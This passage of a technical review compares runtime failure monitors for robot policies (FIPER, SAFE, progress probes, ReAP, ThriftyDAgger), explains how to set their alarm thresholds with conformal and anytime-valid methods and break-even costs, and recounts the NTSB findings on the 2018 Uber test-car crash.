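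The other score is the entropy of the proposed actions. FIPER draws a batch of plans, sorts the proposed positions into bins and computes how evenly they fill the bins. Suppose the robot can go left or right, so half of 100 proposals are at −1 and half are at +1. Their variance is 1 and their entropy is 0.69. If the proposals are instead spread evenly over ten bins between −1 and +1, the variance falls to about 0.33 but the entropy rises to 2.3. Entropy is therefore higher for aimless scatter than for a clear choice between two paths, as a measure of uncertainty should be, whereas variance is lower.

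Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into position) and two tasks with real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They compared the monitors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that triggered no alarm. Guessing gives 0.5. FIPER reached 0.78, compared with 0.74 for action entropy alone, 0.67 for unfamiliarity alone and 0.68 for Sentinel's inconsistency score. On average, FIPER's alarms came 30 per cent of the way to the time limit, compared with 42 per cent for the inconsistency score.

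FIPER sounds an alarm only if both scores are too high. Römer and colleagues compared this rule with one that needs only either score, using several kinds of threshold:

| Alarm needs | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm (share of time limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | changes during the run | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score | changes during the run | 100% | 95% | 2% |
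| Both scores | constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score | constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

With the changing threshold, requiring both scores missed 9 per cent of the failures but removed most of the false alarms. Almost any rule would look better than accepting either score with that threshold, though, because an alarm that sounds almost at once in 95 per cent of good runs is useless. It is fairer to compare rules that catch a similar share of failures. Requiring both scores with the changing threshold caught 91 per cent, and accepting either with the constant threshold caught 93 per cent. Requiring both had a false alarm rate of 35 per cent, against 57 per cent for accepting either, but its alarms came later.

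False alarms in 35 per cent of good runs would be too many for most uses. A third type of threshold, based on conformal prediction, reduced them to 16 per cent but caught only 72 per cent of failures. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type based on how well the method performed on the same five tasks.

### Learning from failed runs

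A classifier predicts failure directly instead of inferring it from unfamiliarity or indecision. Gu and colleagues' system, SAFE, takes the numbers in the VLA's last layer, before the model turns them into an action, and uses a small network to convert them into a failure score. The network learns from successful and failed runs, each labelled only with its outcome.

The classifier might work on new tasks because failures on different tasks seem to produce similar internal numbers in the model. When Gu and colleagues plotted these numbers for ten simulated tasks, failing runs from different tasks clustered in the same region. In one example, the run entered this region only after the robot dropped a pot.

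Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on several VLAs, keeping some tasks out of the classifier's training. They report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. One of the models, OpenVLA, outputs its movements as a series of symbols with a probability for each, so entropy is easy to compute. On the tasks kept out of training, the two entropy scores reached only 50 and 53 per cent, while the variance among ten sampled actions reached 65 per cent and SAFE reached 73 per cent.

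Across all the simulated tests, SAFE reached 78 per cent on new tasks, compared with 71 per cent for sampled variance, though variance did slightly better with the VLA π0 on one set of tasks. Sampling ten actions at each step to measure variance made π0 about 1.5 times slower and a related model 2.2 times slower, while SAFE added less than a millisecond.

SAFE's main drawback is the training data it needs. For the tests on a real robot arm, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, 780 runs in all. Collecting that many failures is feasible when the robot drops a block, but not when failure means torn tissue or a crashed car. Simulated failures would be easier to collect, but Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how well failure detectors transfer from simulation to reality or from one kind of robot to another.

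The labels are also crude, because every step of a failed run is labelled a failure even if the run only goes wrong at the last one. The classifier therefore learns to treat many normal movements as signs of trouble. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, instead train a classifier to give the highest-scoring moment of a failed run a higher score than any moment of a successful one. This improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 per cent over the strongest earlier classifier they tested.

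Their results also show that unfamiliarity predicts failure less well on new tasks. With OpenVLA, the best detector of unfamiliar inputs had a balanced accuracy of 0.76 on tasks it had data for and 0.64 on new ones. A new task looks unfamiliar whether or not the robot is about to fail at it.

### Falling behind schedule

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, found a way to use a VLA's internal numbers without collecting failures. They label each moment of a successful run with the share of the run that remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the internal numbers, learns to estimate this share. The monitor compares the estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ at step $t$ with what an average successful run would have left:

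$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. If $\mu$ is 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100. If the robot has dropped its object by then and the probe estimates that 80 per cent remains, the score is 0.3. But the score also rises when a robot is slow but on course to succeed. A run that will succeed after 300 steps has half the task left at step 150, when an average successful run would have a quarter left. Even a perfect probe would therefore give it a score of 0.25.

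Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this signal and several rivals on the same 600 simulated runs of the VLA π0.5. The runs covered six tasks, and half of them were failures. For the last column, they trained the monitors on three tasks and tested them on the other three, repeating this for every possible split.

| Signal | Needs failed runs | AUC, all tasks | AUC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent plans (from Sentinel) | no | 48% | 48% |
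| Action entropy (from FIPER) | no | 79% | 84% |
| Unfamiliar observations (from FIPER) | no | 87% | 66% |
| Classifier (SAFE) | yes | 93% | 90% |
| Progress probe | no | 91% | 90% |

The progress probe used no failed runs and did almost as well as the classifier. Action entropy, an uncertainty score, also remained effective on new tasks. It has no network to train, so it can't overfit to the training tasks.

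Inconsistency, which did very well in the box-closing test, was no better than guessing here. In Gu and colleagues' tests on new tasks, its AUC was 85 per cent for one VLA and 48 per cent for another. A signal's strong result on one policy is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the next. Everyone who ran these comparisons had also built one of the competing monitors, so a monitor's results deserve more weight when they come from a rival's test than from its own developers' test.

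The probe's alarms often came late. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, it had caught 19 per cent of failures by halfway through the run and 64 per cent by the end. The better-timed version of SAFE had caught 37 per cent by halfway and 72 per cent by the end. With either monitor, a person would have little time to step in after most alarms.

Bhardwaj and colleagues scored individual moments of 120 runs on a real robot arm and report an average AUC of 78 per cent for the probe, 73 for SAFE and 57 for action entropy. However, a plain average across the six tasks is 72 per cent for the probe and 76 for a detector of unfamiliar inputs, so which of the two did better depends on how one combines the tasks.

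The probe did worst at pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling, where its AUC was 26 per cent, meaning it tended to give higher scores to good moments than to bad ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill by chance even when the robot moves normally, and that a few spilled beans change the image too little to affect the model's internal numbers.

### Judging a movement before the robot makes it

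All these monitors use evidence from the present or the past, but the same scene can be safe with one planned movement and dangerous with another. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that tries to predict the outcome of the planned movement.

ReAP has two parts, a detector and a predictor, both trained on successful and failed runs. The detector estimates the risk of failure from the current camera image. Its training target is always 0 for a successful run and rises from 0 to 1 over a failed run. The predictor uses the detector's summary of the image and the robot's planned movements to estimate what the summary will be after those movements. The detector's final stage then estimates the future risk from this predicted summary. ReAP sounds an alarm if either the current or the future risk is too high.

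Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictor used the plan by replacing the planned movements with some from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67, so the plan adds information beyond the image.

ReAP was tested in simulation with four policies. For three of them, uncertainty scores could be computed from the way the policy generates its actions. The best such score had balanced accuracies of 0.78, 0.64 and 0.56 on those three policies, compared with 0.87, 0.79 and 0.78 for ReAP.

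FIPER was much more competitive with ReAP. Although it uses no failed runs, its balanced accuracy was higher than ReAP's on two of the four policies and about the same on a third. On those three, ReAP's main advantage was that it raised alarms earlier. On OpenVLA, ReAP's alarms came on average 33 per cent of the way through failing runs, compared with 81 per cent for FIPER, counting a missed failure as 100 per cent. Failed runs may therefore be worth collecting mainly when an early alarm could still prevent damage.

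On a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, the average balanced accuracy was 0.80 for ReAP, 0.75 for SAFE, 0.69 for FIPER and 0.63 for inconsistency. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms but let the robot continue, so they didn't test whether acting on them would have helped. The policy needs 67 milliseconds to choose its movements, and ReAP's predictor adds about 14. FIPER takes about 225 milliseconds in total because it has to sample many plans.

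### Confident wrong actions

Signals based on a policy's uncertainty have the most difficulty when the policy confidently does the wrong thing. If every sampled plan puts the cup on the wrong shelf, the variance and entropy are low and successive plans agree. FIPER can't raise an alarm either, even if the scene is unfamiliar, because it also requires high entropy.

Ensembles can fail in the same way, as in Huang and colleagues' surgical tests when the needle or ring slid within the robot's grip. The main comparisons in the studies of Sentinel, FIPER, SAFE, progress probes and ReAP don't include an ensemble of separately trained policies, which would take a lot of compute for models with billions of parameters.

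A classifier can catch a confident mistake if the result resembles failures in its training data. In two of Gu and colleagues' examples, the robot missed its grasp and went on to the placing movement with an empty gripper. SAFE raised an alarm both times. It had not been trained on either task, but the kind of failure was familiar. If a robot fails in a way that no training run contains, a classifier may miss it, whereas an uncertainty score might still rise because the situation is unfamiliar.

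Progress measures should catch a robot that confidently does nothing. They are less likely to catch one that smoothly carries out the wrong task, because its internal numbers may look like those of a run that is nearly finished. Sentinel's vision-language model does compare the robot's behaviour with a description of the task and needs no data from failed runs, but it is slow and misses subtle errors.

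The choice of signal therefore depends partly on which failures a team can collect without serious harm. A hospital can't let a robot injure patients to get training examples, so it would have to rely on simulated failures, bench tests or signals trained only on successful runs. A warehouse can collect hundreds of dropped boxes and train a classifier on them. It could also keep an uncertainty score for kinds of failure missing from the training data, but if either signal can stop the robot, it will stop for false alarms from both. Better detection alone doesn't guarantee a better outcome, so *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors together with the interventions their alarms trigger.

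## How is the threshold set, and how many false alarms can it afford?

Engineers usually set the threshold using successful runs, so that only a chosen share of them would have triggered an alarm. How large that share can be depends on how often the machine fails and on how bad a failure is compared with a needless stop. In simulations of robot arms whose failures only wasted time, even an otherwise perfect detector was worth using only if it raised false alarms in at most about 2 to 3 per cent of good runs. Many more false alarms are acceptable when failures injure people, provided that the alarms come in time. All the robot policies below learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, although one system adds a learned Q-value to estimate risk.

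### Percentiles of familiar runs

The simplest method is to run the policy in familiar conditions, record its uncertainty scores and set the threshold at a high percentile. The false alarm rate depends on whether engineers take the percentile over individual decisions or over whole runs. Suppose they record 100 successful runs of 200 decisions each. The 99th percentile of all 20,000 scores leaves 200 scores above the threshold. Those 200 could all come from one run, in which case one run in 100 would have raised a false alarm, or they could be spread two to a run, in which case every run would have raised one.

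To control the alarms per run, engineers can take the highest score from each run and choose a percentile of those 100 values. Römer and colleagues tried both a constant threshold set this way and a changing threshold for FIPER, their monitor that needs two high scores at once. The changing threshold takes a separate percentile at each step, so a run has a new chance of crossing it at every step and nothing limits the alarm rate for the whole run. This helps explain why its false alarm rate was 35 per cent, even though they had set it between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The constant threshold avoids this problem because it is based on each run's highest score.

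### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction turns the percentile of highest scores into a guarantee. Suppose engineers have 19 successful calibration runs and set the threshold at the highest score in any of them. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score. The new run therefore exceeds the threshold with a probability of 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. With $n$ calibration runs and the threshold at the $k$-th highest of their maximum scores, the false-alarm probability is at most

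$$\frac{k}{n+1}$$

The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, but a low false-alarm rate requires many calibration runs. The lowest rate that can be guaranteed is about 9 per cent with 10 runs and about 2 per cent with 50, while a rate of 0.1 per cent takes 999 runs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) had only five calibration runs on a real robot, too few for a 10 per cent threshold, so it reports no false-alarm rate for that robot.

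The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 19 runs, there is about a 14 per cent chance that their threshold has an actual false-alarm rate above 10 per cent.

Scores often rise and fall in a regular way during a task, but a constant threshold doesn't adjust for this. Römer and colleagues therefore also used a conformal band, in which the threshold changes at each step. They used half the calibration runs to calculate the average score at each step, and the other half to find how far above that average the threshold has to be for a chosen share of runs to stay below it from start to finish. Park and colleagues compared a band of this kind with a constant conformal threshold and with a fixed threshold of 0.5 that needs no calibration. The choice made little difference for OpenVLA, but the band did noticeably better than the other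 two for π0.

All of this assumes that new runs resemble the old ones. The guarantee for FIPER covers successful runs in familiar conditions, but its tests also included objects and positions that were new to the policy. The target false-alarm rates ranged from 1 to 10 per cent and averaged 5.5 per cent, while the actual rates averaged 13 per cent with the constant threshold and 16 per cent with the band. The unfamiliar runs probably explain much of the gap, though the researchers had also trained one of the scores on the calibration runs, which the proof doesn't allow. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones an uncertainty trigger is meant to handle. It also doesn't limit missed failures, since a trigger that never fires would satisfy it.

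One remedy is to keep updating the threshold after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* updated it only after successful runs, and false alarms stayed near the target except when several changes occurred together. When the threshold was updated after every run, the high scores of failing runs pushed it up. False alarms fell from 8.2 to 0.5 per cent, but the share of failures caught by the end of the run also fell, from 94 to 29 per cent.

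### A budget of interruptions

A threshold can also be based on how much help is available. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations and requests help from a person, whose corrections become new training data. The person sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may request help.

The system computes two scores, novelty and risk. Novelty is how much the actions proposed by an ensemble of networks differ. Risk is $1 - Q(s,a)$, where the Q-value estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal, with later success counting for less. The system also measures risk because, in familiar but delicate moments such as placing a ring over a peg, the networks may agree and the robot may still fail. With a budget of 1 per cent, the system sets each threshold so that 1 per cent of the situations visited so far score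 above it. The robot requests help if either score exceeds its threshold.

In a simulated ring-and-peg task, the robot requested help because of novelty at 1.15 per cent of steps and because of risk at 0.79 per cent. Each figure is close to the budget the person had offered, but together they come to 1.9 per cent, almost twice that budget. Requests at a small share of steps can also interrupt most runs. After training, the robot still requested help an average of 1.35 times per successful run.

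The robot succeeded in 73 of 100 runs alone and in all 20 runs with a person available to help. Without the risk score it succeeded in 18 of 20 assisted runs, and without the novelty score in 12 of 20. A real da Vinci surgical robot that had to lay a cable around four pegs succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and in all 15 with help. When ten people each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed more tasks with fewer requests under this method than under the earlier ones.

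Hoque and colleagues use stricter thresholds for returning control to the robot than for handing it to a person. The person keeps control until the risk falls below the median risk of earlier situations and the robot's proposed actions are close to the person's. With a single threshold, control could pass back and forth whenever the score hovered around it.

A budget limits interruptions regardless of how often the robot needs help. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available. The robot would then request less help at night, even though its tasks are no easier than during the day.

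### The cost of each mistake

The most direct method is to estimate the expected cost at each possible threshold and choose the lowest. Let $p$ be the share of runs that would fail, $d$ the share of those failures that the trigger catches in time, and $f$ the false-alarm rate. If a timely stop averts harm $h$ and a needless stop costs $c$, the trigger is worth having when $p\,d\,h$ is greater than $(1-p)\,f\,c$, or

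$$\frac{h}{c} > \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,d}$$

Suppose 1 trip in 10,000 would fail, and a trigger catches 95 per cent of failures but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of good trips. In a million trips, it would catch 95 of the 100 failures and stop 9,999 of the 999,900 good trips. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9 per cent, would be correct. There would be about 105 needless stops for each useful one, so to break even, a useful stop must prevent about 105 times as much harm as a needless stop causes.

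Improving detection hardly helps here, because a trigger that catches every failure still causes 100 needless stops for each useful one. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent lowers the number to about 10.5.

This problem is hard to see in tests where failures are common. In Thompson and colleagues' surgical trials, 19 of the 23 alarms from the position threshold were correct, but more than half the runs would have failed. If only 1 run in 100 failed and the error rates stayed the same, about 4 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

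How far to lower a threshold also depends on how much harm a missed failure does compared with a needless intervention. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports results for one detector at two thresholds, on 2,772 runs of the VLA π0.5, of which 135 failed. The higher threshold caught 80 per cent of the failures and raised false alarms on 2.0 per cent of the successful runs. The lower one caught 96 per cent, with false alarms on 6.1 per cent. The lower threshold therefore catches about 22 more failures and adds about 108 false alarms, so it is worth using only if catching one more failure justifies about five needless interventions. The average number of false alarms per caught failure would understate this ratio, because it includes the alarms raised at the higher threshold, most of which were correct.

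### Testing again at every step

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the car will average 3.6 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one every 1,000 hours would require a chance of 1 in 36 million per decision. The car could make fewer separate stops than this if the false alarms come in bursts.

A conformal threshold on each run's highest score avoids this problem for tasks of limited length, but a car that drives all day has no natural run to calibrate on. Anytime-valid monitoring instead keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below a chosen level $\alpha$, which is how *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) sets the same goal and contrasts it with a guarantee for each separate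 observation.

The method works like a series of bets against the claim that all is well. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by a factor at every step. If the claim is true, the factors must average at most 1, so the score isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, so an alarm set to sound at 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever sounding when all is well.

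*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the example of a robot that sometimes ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted. Suppose this should happen in at most 10 per cent of steps. The monitor could multiply the evidence by 2.8 when it happens and by 0.8 when it doesn't, since

$$0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$$

One close approach raises the evidence to 2.8, and five normal steps bring it back below 1. Three close approaches in a row raise it to 22 and set off the alarm. If the robot starts coming too close in half of its steps, the evidence typically grows by about 50 per cent per step and passes 20 after about eight steps.

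Engineers can check the evidence as often as they like. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that older sequential tests required them to fix a stopping rule in advance, but this kind of evidence stays valid even if they decide when to stop after seeing the data.

If the monitor starts afresh with each run, the 5 per cent limit applies to each run separately. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 runs below 5 per cent, engineers can divide the limit by 1,000, which raises the threshold from 20 to 20,000. Because the evidence multiplies with each step, the robot in the example would need only about 25 steps to reach the new threshold, up from eight. At ten decisions a second, the alarm would come after 2.5 seconds instead of 0.8.

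Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, tested such a monitor with an automatic stop. A barrier certificate is a function that gives each state a danger value. The value is at least 1 outside the safe region and should not rise on average from one step to the next. If $\delta_{t+1}$ is the change in the value at the next step, the monitor updates its evidence $M$ by

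$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,(1 + \lambda_t\,\delta_{t+1})$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda_t$, grows when recent values have been rising.

The researchers used the VLA π0.5 to control a robot arm, and caused faults such as turning its commands in the wrong direction or pushing its hand. The arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When an alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints, that number fell to 19, and no run without a fault raised an alarm. In some of those 19 runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger the alarm. The stop did not help the robot complete its tasks. It completed 12 of the 180 without the stop and 10 with it.

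The arm left the workspace in 19 runs when the threshold was lower at the start of a run, but the guaranteed limit on false alarms was then about 27 per cent. With the constant threshold, which kept the limit at 10 per cent, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs.

The guarantee covers the claim that the danger value doesn't rise on average. Cao and colleagues point out that an alarm is evidence against that claim and doesn't directly predict an accident. An ensemble's disagreement comes with no such claim, so engineers would first have to establish how it behaves in normal operation. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) takes a more traditional approach and estimates the normal mean and spread of a score from 50 successful runs. It then uses CUSUM, a quality-control method that adds up how far the scores exceed their normal level. This approach can handle evidence spread over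 many steps, but it again requires calibration runs that resemble the new ones.

### When a failing run can still recover

However it is set, a threshold is useful only if stopping at the alarm improves the result. *RESCUE* tests this for two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated manipulation tasks. The researchers recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. They then restarted from saved states and tried different responses, 128,340 times in all. As a check, they replayed 3,000 saved states without changing anything, and the arm moved exactly as before each time.

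They tried two responses. The first continued the policy with small random changes to its movements. The second was a fixed recovery routine in which the arm paused, sometimes lowered and released what it was holding, and then drew back before the policy resumed. The recoverability horizon is the last moment in a failing run at which a given response could still succeed. In these tests, it was the last saved state from which the response had an estimated success rate of at least 50 per cent.

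In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, which used tasks with altered conditions, 66 runs failed. Only 14 of them had a horizon, because in the others there was no moment at which carrying on would have been good enough. In those 14 runs the horizon came early, at a median of step 44 of 220, shortly after the robot first tried to grasp the object. Where the robot later dropped the object, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so a person watching for a visible mistake would have been too late.

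With the recovery routine, 33 of the failures had a recoverable moment, and the median horizon moved to step 64. When the researchers weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements, the same routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51 in one test and from 51 to 41 out of 87 in another. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on the response, so a trigger's timing is hard to judge until engineers have chosen one.

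Alarms came after the horizon in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon for carrying on. However, the horizon is so early that, with OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

The researchers then calculated whether it would pay to stop at an alarm, reset the scene and start again. A reset costs 1 unit, and running the robot costs $c_t$ per step. They set $c_t$ so that a successful run of median length costs 0.1 units. The false-alarm rate at which the trigger neither saves nor loses anything is

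$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,c_t\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + c_t\,(t_{fa} - T_s) + C_{never}}$$

The top of the second fraction is the running time saved per failure, and the bottom is the cost of a false alarm. For OpenVLA-OFT, a monitor that measured how long the arm had gone without moving noticeably gave these inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
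| $d$ | share of failures with an alarm | 0.879 |
| $T_f$ | length of a failed run | 220 steps |
| $t_d$ | average time of a correct alarm | step 133 |
| $t_{fa}$ | average time of a false alarm | step 61.9 |
| $T_s$ | natural length of the good runs it interrupted | 116 steps |
| $C_{never}$ | cost of completing a task without a trigger | 0.2972 |
| $c_t$ | cost per step (0.1 ÷ 97) | 0.00103 |

A correct alarm saves the remaining 87 steps, or 0.0897 units. Since the monitor catches 87.9 per cent of failures, it saves 0.0788 units per failure on average.

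A false alarm costs one reset. It also saves the 54.1 steps that the good run still needed, worth 0.0558, but the robot has to complete the task afresh at an average cost of 0.2972. The total is 1.2414 units, almost 14 times what a correct alarm saves. The break-even rate is therefore

$$f^* = \frac{0.1372}{0.8628} \times \frac{0.0788}{1.2414} = 0.0101$$

or 1.01 per cent. The researchers had set the threshold for 5 per cent false alarms, and on new runs the actual rate was 7.25 per cent. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would catch about 121 failures and save 10.8 units, but it would also interrupt about 63 good runs at a cost of 77.7. Using it raised the cost of each completed task by 0.0835 units, or 28 per cent. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45 per cent and the actual rate 7.04 per cent.

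A better detector could not have tolerated many more false alarms. Even one that catches every failure at the first step saves only the 220 steps of each failed run, or 0.23 units. Depending on when the false alarms occur, it could tolerate a false-alarm rate of 2.8 to 3.3 per cent with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4 per cent with π0.5.

The other monitors also raised the cost per task. A classifier modelled on SAFE ranked failures well, but with a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, it raised false alarms in 26.5 per cent of successful runs on new tasks. An uncertainty score, the spread of eight actions sampled from π0.5, increased the cost least, by an estimated 0.0235 units per task, with a false-alarm rate of 2.3 per cent.

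The researchers also chose the threshold with the lowest expected cost for each of eight combinations of monitor and response. In five of them, that threshold produced no alarms on new runs. Only one combination seemed to reduce the cost, and the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

### A clock that looked like a perfect detector

These same monitors passed 61 of 75 checks on the usual measures of detection and timing, with five measures applied in each of 15 comparisons. But none of the comparisons showed a monitor clearly reducing losses relative to leaving the robot alone.

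Part of the reason is that every failed run lasted until the 220-step limit, while successful runs ended earlier. A score that only counted elapsed time, with no information about the robot, separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 in every test. The AUC of the monitor in the worked example fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when it was calculated on only the early part of each run. A high AUC over whole runs therefore means little when failed runs last longer than successful ones.

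### When failure means injury

The low break-even rates depend on failures doing little harm. All 262 failures were timeouts in a simulator, which broke no objects and injured no one, and the researchers assumed the losses from time and resets instead of measuring them. The assumed value of time made little difference. The monitor in the worked example still produced a net loss when a successful run was counted as anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. The failure rate mattered more. For the weakened OpenVLA-OFT policies, the SAFE-style classifier reduced overall losses in three of six tests, with the largest reduction where 34 per cent of runs failed. The response to an alarm also mattered, since using the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the losses from alarms by a factor of 3 to 13.

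The result of the worked example changes quickly if each failure also causes damage. Suppose every correct alarm comes early enough to prevent that damage. The expected loss from a fresh attempt also rises, because that attempt may fail too. The 7.25 per cent false-alarm rate then breaks even when the damage is equivalent to about 0.6 resets. If the damage is equivalent to ten resets, the break-even rate is about 50 per cent.

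Late alarms limit this gain. If only one correct alarm in five comes in time to prevent the damage, the damage must be as bad as about 4.7 resets for the same monitor to be worthwhile. The break-even rate then stays below about 18 per cent, however serious the injury. Above that rate, stopping good runs and starting again exposes people to more new failures than the timely alarms prevent. An alarm that comes after the injury can still save robot time, so a calculation based on time alone would overstate its benefit.

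Needless stops can also cause injuries. In the example of a million trips, the trigger causes about 105 needless stops for each useful one. If one in 105 needless stops leads to a crash as bad as the one a useful stop prevents, the trigger does as much harm as good. A gentle stop at the roadside is unlikely to be that dangerous, but emergency braking in fast traffic might be.

### A car that delayed braking to avoid false alarms

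Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous too. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The car didn't use an uncertainty trigger of the kind described above, but its developers faced the same choice between false alarms and missed emergencies.

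The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour.

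The software then started what the developers called action suppression. It held back the brakes for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The company told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked back at the road about one second before the impact.

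When the delay ended, the collision was 0.2 seconds away. The software was designed to brake fully only if that could still prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

The delay was only part of the problem, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. If the car had braked at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 18 miles per hour. With the limit on build-up, it would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. An earlier warning would have helped far more. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded, assuming ideal sensors. In 17 of 20 simulated variations the car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at less than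 10 miles per hour. Uber had designed the car to switch off Volvo's system whenever Uber's software was driving.

The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The software could have alerted her at the start of the delay without braking. A needless sound does much less harm than needless hard braking, so the threshold for a warning can be lower than the threshold for braking. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable, and kept Volvo's emergency braking available while the software was driving.

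## Does uncertainty rise on inputs unlike the training data?

Uncertainty often rises on inputs unlike the training data, but this is not guaranteed. In a simulated landing task, an ensemble detected a moved landing pad more reliably the further researchers moved it. In a later comparison, an uncertainty score based on dropout was little better than guessing at detecting a change in gravity or another physical property. Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would not predict failure perfectly, because agents sometimes fail in familiar situations and succeed in unfamiliar ones.

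These detection tests used agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulators. Some of the evidence on ensembles comes from image classifiers, which learn from labelled images, and the robot-arm examples come from imitation learning.

### Why networks should disagree where they have no data

A trigger based on an ensemble relies on networks trained on the same data agreeing on inputs like that data and disagreeing on others. The usual explanation is that networks that start from different random weights tend to reach different solutions, which fit the training data about equally well but give different answers on other inputs. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) describes this explanation as an "informal intuition".

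A small example from linear models shows when this works. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and the second input was zero throughout training. Training fixes the first weight but never changes the second, so each copy of the model keeps the random value it started with. If the second input is now 1, the copies disagree by exactly the spread of those starting values. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives the general formula for the variance at a new input $x$:

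$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P x \rVert^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights, and $Px$ is the part of the input that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. The variance in the example is 1 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.01 with $\alpha = 0.1$, although the training data provide equally little information about the second input in both cases.

Now suppose the second input stays at zero and the first is a hundred times larger than it ever was in training. $Px$ is then zero, and the copies agree exactly because they all extend the same straight line. If the true relationship doesn't follow that line, they all make the same error. Larger networks are not linear, but members of an ensemble usually share one architecture, so they can also extrapolate in similar ways.

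### How an ensemble can agree on a mistake

Networks can also learn the same misleading clue. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a simplicity bias, the tendency of models to learn the simplest feature that works on the training data. Suppose every car that slowed down in training had its brake lights on. Ten networks that drive from camera images could all learn to rely on the lights, which is simpler than judging whether the gap is closing. All ten may then predict that a slowing car with broken brake lights will keep its speed.

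The early layers of a network may also lose the details that distinguish a new scene from familiar ones. These layers turn an image into a list of features, and training only encourages them to keep the differences that mattered in training. If a horse-drawn cart produces almost the same features as a car, the later layers will treat it as a car. Ensembles that share their early layers to save computation are especially prone to this error, since every member receives the same features.

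Value networks trained on the same targets can agree on an error, because those targets are themselves built on value estimates. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 5, but the shared target is 30. All the networks learn a value of about 30, and their agreement hides the error. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) found that many methods use an ensemble with shared targets to make an agent cautious, but that this can make it optimistic instead.

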